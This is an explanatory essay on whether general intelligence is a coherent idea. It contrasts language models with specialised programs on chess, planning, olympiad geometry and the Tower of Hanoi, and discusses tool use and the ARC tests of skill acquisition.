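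The theorem shows that any learner, including a person, must assume something about its problems to do better than chance, but not how restrictive that assumption has to be. By the same measure, the learner does no better than a device that ignores the three observations and always predicts "on", since both are right for eight wirings. Anyone who denies that people are general because they have no advantage across all possible problems is therefore using a standard by which learning is useless. This is awkward for Goldfeder and colleagues, who want AI research to aim for faster learning.

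Goldfeder and colleagues present another argument as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a separate one. A system with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. A hundred units gives ten to each of ten tasks, but only 0.0001 to each of a million. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but note that it can hurt performance when the tasks compete, an effect called negative transfer. They cite AlphaFold as a system that succeeded by concentrating on one problem. It is good evidence that specialists can reach greater depth, but people who define general intelligence by breadth already accept that.

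### General or universal

LeCun had already called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" in December 2025, on *EP20* (2025) of The Information Bottleneck, a podcast co-hosted by his later co-author Shwartz-Ziv. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), LeCun granted that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but said there are many they cannot imagine.

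Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted that Hassabis was right. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, but his claim was about what a system could learn in principle. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can carry out any computation if given the right program. Hassabis considers the human brain and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

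Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, arguing that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. General intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, would mean adapting to any computable task given the resources. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, though they doubt this is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

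Chess shows why time matters. A person with enough paper could follow Deep Blue's program by hand and choose the same moves. Even at a very optimistic one position a second, they would need more than six years to do what Deep Blue did in one second, and about 1,100 years to match three minutes of its search. Nobody would say that this person plays chess as well as Deep Blue. Kenny Easwaran, a commenter on Daily Nous, similarly argues that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine but usually runs much more slowly, so it may be much less intelligent. He adds that the intelligence might belong to the code the machine receives.

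Hassabis's standard is too generous if capacity in principle is enough to meet it. Deep Blue's computers would also qualify, because they could have run any program that fitted in their memory, including one that learns, even though they had no such program. The test should be whether a system can find a way to do a new task in a reasonable time, without someone else supplying the method.

Hassabis was more persuasive when he said it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, as well as science and the 747. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, calculus or flying an airliner, yet many people become competent in at least one of them. This counts against the view of Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt well to tasks that mattered in evolution and can't reach a high level at many others. Human adaptability clearly has limits, but these examples show that those limits lie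 well beyond the tasks of survival.

According to Fast Company, many people in AI and neuroscience disagree with LeCun and argue that humans are generalists, especially compared with "machine savants like calculators". This seems to be the ordinary meaning of "general". A general hospital doesn't treat every kind of illness, but it treats more kinds than an eye clinic does. Chollet likewise calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as a contradiction in terms and deny that they are merely arguing about words. They argue that researchers who mistake human abilities for general ones may set the needlessly narrow goal of imitating people. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another goal, but it doesn't show that human abilities are as narrow as a calculator's.

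The disagreement arises partly because "general" has several technical meanings. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight from the machine learning literature. One is the variety of tasks a system performs. Another distinguishes a system that developers could train for any task from one that performs many tasks fixed in advance. People are general in the first sense but probably can't be trained for every possible task, so LeCun and Hassabis could both be right about different things.

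In a passage Easwaran quotes, Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody is generally intelligent. They called it coherent and philosophically interesting but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Two of the best-known people in AI had argued about it in public less than two months earlier.

### Abilities that conflict with one another

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, also denies that there is any general intelligence, "artificial or natural", as she told Scientific American. This is because she thinks intelligence consists of several abilities, and that being good at one can make a person worse at another.

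Her main example is the conflict between trying new things (exploring) and using what already works (exploiting). In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the spoon on the side and turns it over, and much of what he does gets him no food. An adult who wanted to eat would get more food but learn less about spoons. Young children are fast, flexible learners and poor long-term planners. The abstract for her lecture in Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth* (2025) extends this to a whole life, with childhood for exploring, adulthood for gathering resources, and old age for caring for others and passing on culture.

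People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, which suggests that humans do have some general intelligence. Many psychologists attribute this correlation to a common factor, called g. Gopnik replies that IQ tests mostly measure how well people do at school, and that doing well at school can conflict with exploring. Scientific American reports that the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan also disputes the common factor and thinks such tests reflect what a culture currently values. The correlation alone doesn't prove that a single faculty causes it, because good health or good schooling could improve several abilities at once.

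Gopnik's view is a strong objection to the idea that general intelligence is one quantity that a machine could have more of. It is a much weaker objection to a definition based on breadth, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who score ten separate abilities and don't need a common faculty behind them. A person with several conflicting abilities still has a much broader range than a program with one. Gopnik also distinguishes between specialists, calling a kitten a genuinely intelligent agent but regarding language models as a cultural technology, a way to get information from other people, like print and libraries.

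### Why a fixed program still falls short

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because a list of skills to test would never end. They do not conclude that Deep Blue is as intelligent as a person, or that a large enough set of fixed skills would be a good goal.

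A calculator and Deep Blue both score zero by this measure because neither adapts, although Deep Blue plays chess better than humans. LeCun applies a similar standard to language models. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he suggests that they are not intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, not by accumulated knowledge or learned skills. Someone can therefore reject the idea of general intelligence and still deny that calculators are intelligent, for much the same reason as Chollet.

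Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but speed and Chollet's efficiency can give opposite results. AlphaZero played millions of practice games of chess in hours, so it learned in far less time than Carlsen but needed far more games. Goldfeder and colleagues mention both speed and efficiency "under realistic resource constraints" but don't say how to weigh them. They also don't specify which tasks count as useful, though a definition that covers every task humans can do is already close to what many people mean by general intelligence.

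### A mind made of specialised parts

Anyone who thinks people are specialists has to explain how they do so many different things. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as "a system of systems", an idea Marvin Minsky had developed in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Each does something too simple to need intelligence, and intelligence comes from the way they work together. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another grasps it, another puts it in place, and a fourth only calls on the others in the right order.

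Minsky thought that the organisation of the agents had to change as a child learned. Young children who watch someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one often say that there is now more water. Minsky's explanation was that an agent that compares heights determines their answer. An older child also notices that the water is narrower, so the agents that judge appearance give conflicting answers, and the child relies instead on another agent, which recalls that nobody added any water. The older child may have had all these abilities when younger, but has since learned which to rely on. Minsky credited his colleague Seymour Papert with the principle that some of the most important steps in mental growth are new ways of managing skills one already has.

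A person might consist of specialised parts, so having them is no objection to a machine. Minsky's account doesn't imply that any large collection of specialists is a mind, because much depends on how the specialists direct one another and whether they can get better at it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the future of AI in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that developers could use many specialised services, such as translation, design or programming, to provide the broad abilities that many researchers expected from a single agent with its own goals. None of the services would need a goal beyond its current task. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. It could cover new tasks because one of the services would develop new ones. He also distinguished learning from competence. People call a child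 intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being able to perform, and in software different systems can do the two jobs.

Some language models contain many sub-networks and a small network, called a router, that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an acknowledgement that even apparently general models depend on specialisation. But the router and the sub-networks learn together, and developers do not normally assign each sub-network a subject, so the sub-networks are parts of one learner rather than a collection of finished programs.

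### A thousand programs and a switch

Suppose an engineer connects a thousand specialised programs to a switch that picks one for each request. The collection includes a calculator, Deep Blue, MYCIN and a timetable solver. Neither the programs nor the switch can learn.

The simplest switch is a menu, which leaves the user to understand the problem and choose the program. The engineer could instead write keyword rules that send any request containing "chess" to Deep Blue and any containing "headache" to MYCIN. This works as long as people phrase their requests as the engineer expected. But a parent might write that her daughter lost at chess, now has a headache and wonders whether to go to her piano lesson. Her message would trigger both rules, although neither program could help her.

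A better switch would have to work out what the parent wants. If one of the programs suited the request, the switch would also have to put the request into a form the program accepts and explain the result. It wouldn't need to be able to do the programs' work, just as a family doctor can refer patients for operations she couldn't perform. But the doctor has to understand enough about every kind of complaint to choose the right specialist and to recognise a patient who needs none of them. Similarly, the more subjects the collection covers, the more the switch has to understand. A switch that could handle any request in ordinary language would need much of the breadth that people want from general intelligence.

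The collection can do some things that no single program was built for, but only if the switch can use several programs in turn. For example, it could find the cheapest weekend for a chess tournament by having the timetable solver list the possible dates and the calculator add up the costs. A thousand programs can form almost a billion sequences of three different programs (1,000 × 999 × 998). Such combinations are the best argument for crediting a hand-written collection with breadth beyond its list of skills. But most of the sequences are useless, so someone has to give the switch a way to find the right one.

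Other requests can't be met by any sequence of the programs. For example, a user might invent a private shorthand, supply twenty translated examples and ask for the rest of a notebook to be translated into ordinary English. If none of the thousand programs can learn from examples, the collection will fail, and it won't improve with time. The engineer could add a program for that shorthand, but then the engineer would have done the learning, as Deep Blue's team did between games. Adding a prepared answer for every possible request would turn the collection into Block's look-up table.

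Drexler's proposal avoids this problem because it includes a service that develops new services, which replaces the engineer. The collection as a whole could then learn new skills even if each finished program never changed, so having fixed parts would not be enough to rule it out as generally intelligent. The original thousand programs have only the other kind of generality that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish, the ability to perform many tasks fixed in advance.

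Even without learning, the collection might be expert in more subjects than any one person. By the reasoning of Chen and colleagues, as Johnson reports it, it would be unfair to hold a language model to the combined standard of the best mathematician, the best doctor and the best chess player, because no single person meets it. The thousand programs could come closer to that standard than any person does and still be unable to tell the parent whether her daughter should go to her piano lesson.

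## Language models against specialised programs at the programs' own tasks

A language model could at least talk to the parent about the piano lesson, but many of the thousand programs would beat it at their own tasks. People disagree about whether this counts against calling it generally intelligent. Gary Marcus thinks failures at arithmetic count against it, while Chen and colleagues accept that a generally intelligent machine can have the errors and gaps that people have.

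People lose to calculators and chess programs too, so when a language model loses to one, this usually shows only a lack of depth. How it loses can be more informative. Someone who correctly explains how a bishop moves, then slides one along a row, has a worse problem than weak chess, because they don't apply a rule they can state. A tester who relied on the explanation would have overestimated them. Such failures also weaken Chen and colleagues' inference from tested abilities to untested ones.

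### Chess against an opponent that moves at random

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, first tested whether language models could finish a chess game against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn, it could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or if it took ten steps without making a move.

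Even a beginner should rarely lose to an opponent that moves at random. The 15 reasoning models, which were trained to write out long working before they answer, won 45.4% of their games on average, while the 29 other models won 0.7%. The random player never checkmated a reasoning model, and it checkmated the other models in only 2.8% of their games. Models' failures to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving illegal moves, ended 71.9% of the other models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models' games.

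OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, was the only model to win all 30 games. Kolasani and colleagues then matched a few of the better models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The best of them, o3 at its low setting, reached a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the site's average player and far below a master.

### Newer models and illegal moves

Developers have since replaced all these models. A public leaderboard, chessbenchllm, rates language models released up to November 2026 on a scale that approximates the ratings of Lichess, another chess website. Each model receives the board and the moves so far, and replies with a single move. A model gets one chance to correct an illegal move, and a second illegal move counts as a forfeit.

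| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, an engine that uses search | 2357 | Fixed | 64 | 100% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% | At least $1.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |
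| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% | $1.63 |
| Random mover | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% | At least $1.06 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% | $0.15 |

The best language models now play chess like strong club players, although Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games. They are still far behind specialised chess programs. Eubos, which is much weaker than Stockfish, won 63 of its 64 games and drew the other. The leaderboard's operator expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

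The random mover probably ranks above GPT-4 because of forfeits. It has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, although a player that moves at random rarely checkmates anyone. Small differences in how often a player's moves are legal can greatly change how often it forfeits. If a second illegal move anywhere in a game loses it, and errors are independent, a player whose moves are legal 97.2% of the time would forfeit about 31% of games in which it had to make 40 moves. At 99.5%, it would forfeit fewer than 2%.

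Chess ratings are also a poor measure of how general a model is. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, rates more than 1,200 points above GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, but few people would call it the more general model. A single model's rating can vary greatly with its settings. Gemini 3 Pro's rating was 1963 when it reasoned at length before each move and 623 when it reasoned less.

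Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids the problem of forfeits. It consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025, the best language model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five experienced players, given 20 puzzles each, solved between 40% and 75%, even though their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set. Epoch AI thinks chess has little broader significance, but that the puzzles plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning.

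Language models also make illegal moves, which is a separate problem from their low ratings. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that models made more illegal moves as the rules became more complex, with few in noughts and crosses and more in Connect Four and chess. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, and asked them to reject each one instead of evaluating it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a violation and evaluated the position anyway.

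The models play from a text description, which is arguably closer to blindfold chess than to sitting at a board. This could account for many of their illegal moves, since a person who knew the rules perfectly might also lose track of a bishop. But Kolasani and colleagues and chessbenchllm both supplied a printed diagram, and a person who could look at one would make few illegal moves.

Deep Blue had the opposite limitation. It generated only legal moves but could not explain the rules. A person who can do one can usually do the other. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell argues more generally that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in current AI systems. If she is right, a tester has to check each ability of a language model separately, and a long list of successes is weaker evidence of breadth than it would be for a person.

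This was a strong objection against the models of 2023 to 2025. It is weaker against the best models of late 2026, which give a legal move at the first attempt more than 99% of the time. But much of this improvement comes from reasoning before they answer. Without that reasoning, the share of GPT-5.5's moves that were legal fell from 97.2% to 93.1%.

### Planning

Language models have caught up with hand-written programs in planning, at least on one demanding test. A planner is a program, not written for any particular domain, that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. If a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London, the plan is to load the package, drive and unload it. Real tasks may need hundreds of steps.

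For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains such as stacking blocks and moving goods. The language models received the same formal descriptions as the planners, with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes for each task. A later revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026.

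They also ran every task with its names replaced by random strings, so that a language model could not use the meanings of words like "drive" and "truck". This makes no difference to a planner, which uses only the structure of the description.

| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360 | With names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
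| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, but that lead could easily disappear with a different choice of domains. The model solved 44 of the 45 tasks in Childsnack, a domain about serving sandwiches, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But it solved only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34, and 36 in an elevator domain where every planner solved all 45.

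The disguised tasks test whether the models relied on familiar words. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised, so it evidently relied on familiar words to some extent. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, down from 245. Its written working showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the disguise, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them than in the undisguised versions, so remembered solutions can't account for most of its results.

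The planners typically need seconds on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the planners use several orders of magnitude less energy. A language model can also write an invalid plan, which the checker must discard. Planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

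This result is evidence about the range of tasks language models can do, as well as how well they do them. Several earlier studies had concluded that language models could not plan, which would be a gap covering a whole kind of mental task. A score of 205 or 245 closes much of that gap, whether or not it beats LAMA. The researchers also wrote the formal descriptions for both sides, so the test did not measure the ability to start from ordinary words, which should be a language model's main advantage. Google and OpenAI have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, so current models may do better.

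### Olympiad geometry without a neural network

In geometry, hand-written programs recently overtook a system that learned. Google DeepMind introduced that system, AlphaGeometry, in January 2024 and tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Its rule-based engine derives facts from the given ones until no more follow. Many proofs need an extra point that isn't in the problem, and a neural network trained on 100 million artificial examples proposes these points. According to its developers, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems, while an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 and an average contestant 15.2.

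In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues tried a technique that the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. Wu's method turns a geometry problem into algebra and checks whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the equations for the premises.

A simple example is the theorem that lines drawn from the two ends of a diameter to another point on the circle meet at a right angle. If the ends are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point is at (x, y), the third point is on the circle when x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines are perpendicular when (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. This multiplies out to the same equation, so the theorem holds except when the third point is at one of the two ends, where there is no angle. Wu's method finds such exceptions automatically. An olympiad problem produces many equations, and the program has to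 eliminate variables step by step.

Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems on a laptop, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed. Fourteen of the 15 took under five seconds each. Together with a rule-based engine, it solved 21, close to an average silver medallist's 22.9. People had to translate the problems by hand, and the software could not express four of them.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neural network with hand-written rules for which points to add. For example, if three lines happen to meet at one point, that point is probably worth adding. The paper's program, HAGeo, looks for such coincidences in a numerical version of the diagram. It picks some of the candidates at random, runs the engine again and repeats this up to 4,096 times.

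HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems without a neural network, within an hour and a half on a 64-core machine. An olympiad gold medallist checked the proofs. Duan and colleagues found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which reduced its score to 24. HAGeo solved 64.3% of a harder set of 409 problems, while AlphaGeometry solved 43.3% with roughly the same number of attempts.

AlphaGeometry is itself a specialist, so its defeat is not direct evidence about general language models. It does show that a program can still reach great depth at a hard mathematical task without learning. Only one of these comparisons involved a general language model, GPT-4, which suggested the extra points for a rule-based engine. Together they solved 15 problems, no more than Wu's method alone. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard across the whole olympiad,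 which also includes algebra, combinatorics and number theory.

The set of 30 also favours the specialised programs, because it contains only problems that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while its successor solved 84%. When Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o translate HAGeo's harder set, fewer than 20% of its translations passed a numerical check, and people had to revise the rest. These solvers are narrow even within geometry, and part of their range depends on the people and models that translate problems for them.

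### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, the largest to its destination, and then the n − 1 on top of it. A program of a few lines can apply this rule to any number of disks. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

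In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move in this and three other puzzles. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. They allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

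Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles were large enough. As the puzzles neared that size, the models reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the models did no better when given an explicit algorithm, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the procedure as well as finding it. A follow-up study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that the models broke rules, repeated positions and produced invalid sequences, mostly in puzzles with more than about eight disks.

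*BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, failed the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi with the rules stated in its prompt. Its first 22 moves were correct, but on the 23rd it put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. After 63 moves it wrote that all the disks had reached the target peg, although the shortest solution takes 127.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of Apple's study. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's most clearly correct criticism concerns another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, yet Apple's researchers marked the models as failing these cases.

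Lawsen's argument about the Tower of Hanoi is less successful. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. But most models failed before nine disks, for which the full list of moves needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short to save space. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Cutting answers short could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move in the middle of one.

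Small errors may be a better explanation. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 73% chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks. For eight disks and 255 moves, the chance is about 8%, and for ten disks it is practically zero. Accuracy over the whole puzzle would collapse even though the model was no worse at any single move. A person who wrote out 255 moves without checking might do no better, but most people would notice if they had put a large disk on top of a small one.

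Newer results are evidence against the idea that language models are generally unable to follow long procedures. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5, without tools, produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. That is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, although elevator problems are more forgiving.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of writing out the solution itself. The full list would have 32,767 moves and take about 330,000 tokens. The models wrote the program in fewer than 5,000 tokens, with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen concludes that the models understood the puzzle and that Apple had tested their ability to write out long answers.

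### Who gets the credit for a tool

If a computer then runs the program, every move will be correct. Whether this counts as the language model's success depends on how we treat tool use, in which a model calls another program during a task. A model could meet Marcus's demand for reliable square roots by using a calculator, as most people would.

The simplest case is a model that passes a chess position to Stockfish and repeats the answer. It would beat any grandmaster. So would Block's Jones if he copied his moves from Stockfish instead of from a grandmaster, but nobody would credit him with playing well. The model does deserve credit for recognising a chess problem, choosing a suitable program, giving it the position in the right form and explaining the result. The thousand programs could not help the parent because their switch could not do this kind of work. Using a tool well is therefore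 evidence of broad ability, even when the tool supplies the specialised skill.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using strengths in some areas to make up for serious weaknesses in others, which they think can create a brittle illusion of general ability. One of their examples is a model that searches for facts because it can't reliably recall them. Searching improves its answers, but also hides its lack of a memory that keeps growing with experience, an ability on which they gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

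This objection is strong where a tool replaces only part of an ability. A search engine can supply yesterday's news, but it can't supply what a user taught the model last week unless someone saved it. A calculator, however, does all of multiplication, so a model that always had one and always used it correctly would have no practical weakness at multiplication. Measuring the model alone would still require taking the calculator away.

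Kolasani and colleagues varied how two models got information while playing chess against the random opponent, with 30 games for each setting. A score of 50 means as many losses as wins.

| What the model could use | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that show the board and list the legal moves, on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Legal moves already in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
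| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |

Grok 3 Mini fits Hendrycks and colleagues' description. It had a winning record with the list of legal moves and a losing record without it, so the tool had been hiding a weakness. o4-mini scored higher without the tool than with it, and highest when the prompt supplied the same information. Apparently the information helped, but having to request it caused trouble. The difference between 73.3 and 86.7 is only four games won instead of lost, so it may be chance. Still, access to a tool evidently doesn't give a model all of the tool's ability.

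In geometry, it can be hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the engine. HAGeo's engine solved 15 of the 30 olympiad problems on its own. When Duan and colleagues had it add points at random, it solved 25, one more than they reported for AlphaGeometry with its trained network. Without a comparison to random suggestions, a high score for a model and an engine together is therefore weak evidence that the model's suggestions were clever.

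A tool's limits can also limit the model that uses it. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language model that works with a geometry engine. It solved 44 of 50 olympiad problems after training on 13,000 examples, about 0.004% of the number used for AlphaGeometry2. Most of the problems it missed involved calculations that such engines can't express. A person using the engine could try algebra instead.

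### When the model writes the solver

A model deserves more credit when it writes its own solver. Chollet credits Deep Blue's games to its engineers, and by the same reasoning, a language model that wrote a chess program from scratch would deserve credit for the program's games. The program's wins would be evidence that the model was good at programming, but not that it could play chess itself. Lawsen likewise showed that models could produce a method for the Tower of Hanoi, which is compatible with Apple's finding that similar models could not reliably carry one out.

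However, the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can devise a method, because it is a standard exercise in programming courses. The models may have reproduced a solution that appeared many times in their training data, in which case the people who wrote it deserve most of the credit. A better test would add an unfamiliar rule, such as that no disk may make two moves in a row to the same peg. The model would have to detect that the usual program no longer worked, then write another or show that the puzzle had become impossible.

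People who define general intelligence by breadth can accept both tools that developers attach to a model and tools that the model writes itself, provided they decide beforehand what belongs to the system. It is reasonable, for example, to test a language model sold with a calculator as one product. The difference between the two kinds of tool matters much more to people who define general intelligence by learning. An attached calculator is built-in knowledge, like Deep Blue's rules, and Chollet would give the model no credit for it, but a solver that the model writes for an unfamiliar problem is a newly acquired skill. If the surrounding software saves that solver for later use, the system keeps the skill even though the model's parameters have not changed.

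## Tests meant to separate general ability from prepared skill

A language model that writes a solver for a standard puzzle may have learned the solver from its training data. Testing whether it can learn a new skill requires tasks that neither the model nor its developers could have prepared for. Chollet designed a set of such tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. He published it in 2019, and it now has three versions.

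### The puzzles and the knowledge they assume

Each puzzle in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A grid has at most 30 × 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the single rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

For example, the first grid might contain several green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same, except that the inside of each closed outline is yellow. After seeing two or three such pairs, most people could colour a new grid correctly, even if its outlines had unfamiliar shapes.

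Reading more books gives no advantage at this puzzle. Chollet wanted people and machines to start from the same knowledge, so he limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and that a closed shape has an inside. Programmers are allowed to build these ideas into a machine, since people start with them too. The designers of the latest version also avoided letters, digits, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

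A calculator or Deep Blue would score zero, because neither could take in a grid, let alone infer a rule from one.

### A search program solves a fifth of them

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosted a contest on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 that 913 teams entered. The winning program had no neural network and solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations.

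Such a library might contain operations like "rotate the grid", "keep only the largest object" and "fill every enclosed area". The program tries the operations one at a time, then in chains, and keeps any chain that turns the first grid into the second in every worked pair. It then applies that chain to the new grid. With 100 operations there are 10,000 chains of two steps and 100 million of four, so the search soon takes too long unless the library contains nearly the right operation. For the puzzle with the green outlines, a single operation might be enough.

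This program is hard to classify. By the definition used so far, it did not learn, because its author wrote all its behaviour and it did not improve with practice. Yet it found each rule from a few examples, in puzzles that neither it nor its author had seen, which is roughly what a language model does when it learns within a conversation. The program would still score low on Chollet's formula, because most of each solution was already in the library. But the contest scored only the share of puzzles solved, regardless of what programmers had built in.

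In their 2025 paper on the second version of the test, Chollet and four colleagues noted that the 2020 teams had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all by some kind of brute-force search. They concluded that a large share of the puzzles were poor evidence of general intelligence. This looks like the AI effect, since the standard rose after specialised programs had met part of it. But Chollet had argued from the start that built-in knowledge can produce skill without intelligence, and these programs could do nothing except solve coloured-grid puzzles.

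### Preparing for puzzles nobody has seen

Searches of this kind dominated ARC-AGI-1 for three more years. In 2024 neural networks overtook them using test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters to each puzzle's worked examples before answering. The foundation's paper reports a score of 53.5% for this method, and the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 55.5% for the team MindsAI. Language models that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly in March 2026, but OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason first, had made rapid progress.

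ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 in the first version. The winner of that year's contest, a small model that NVIDIA researchers had trained on artificial puzzles, solved 24%.

The foundation believes that training had by then prepared the largest language models for both versions, whether or not their developers intended it. ARC stores its colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or explain the numbers, but the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model's training evidently included a good deal of ARC data.

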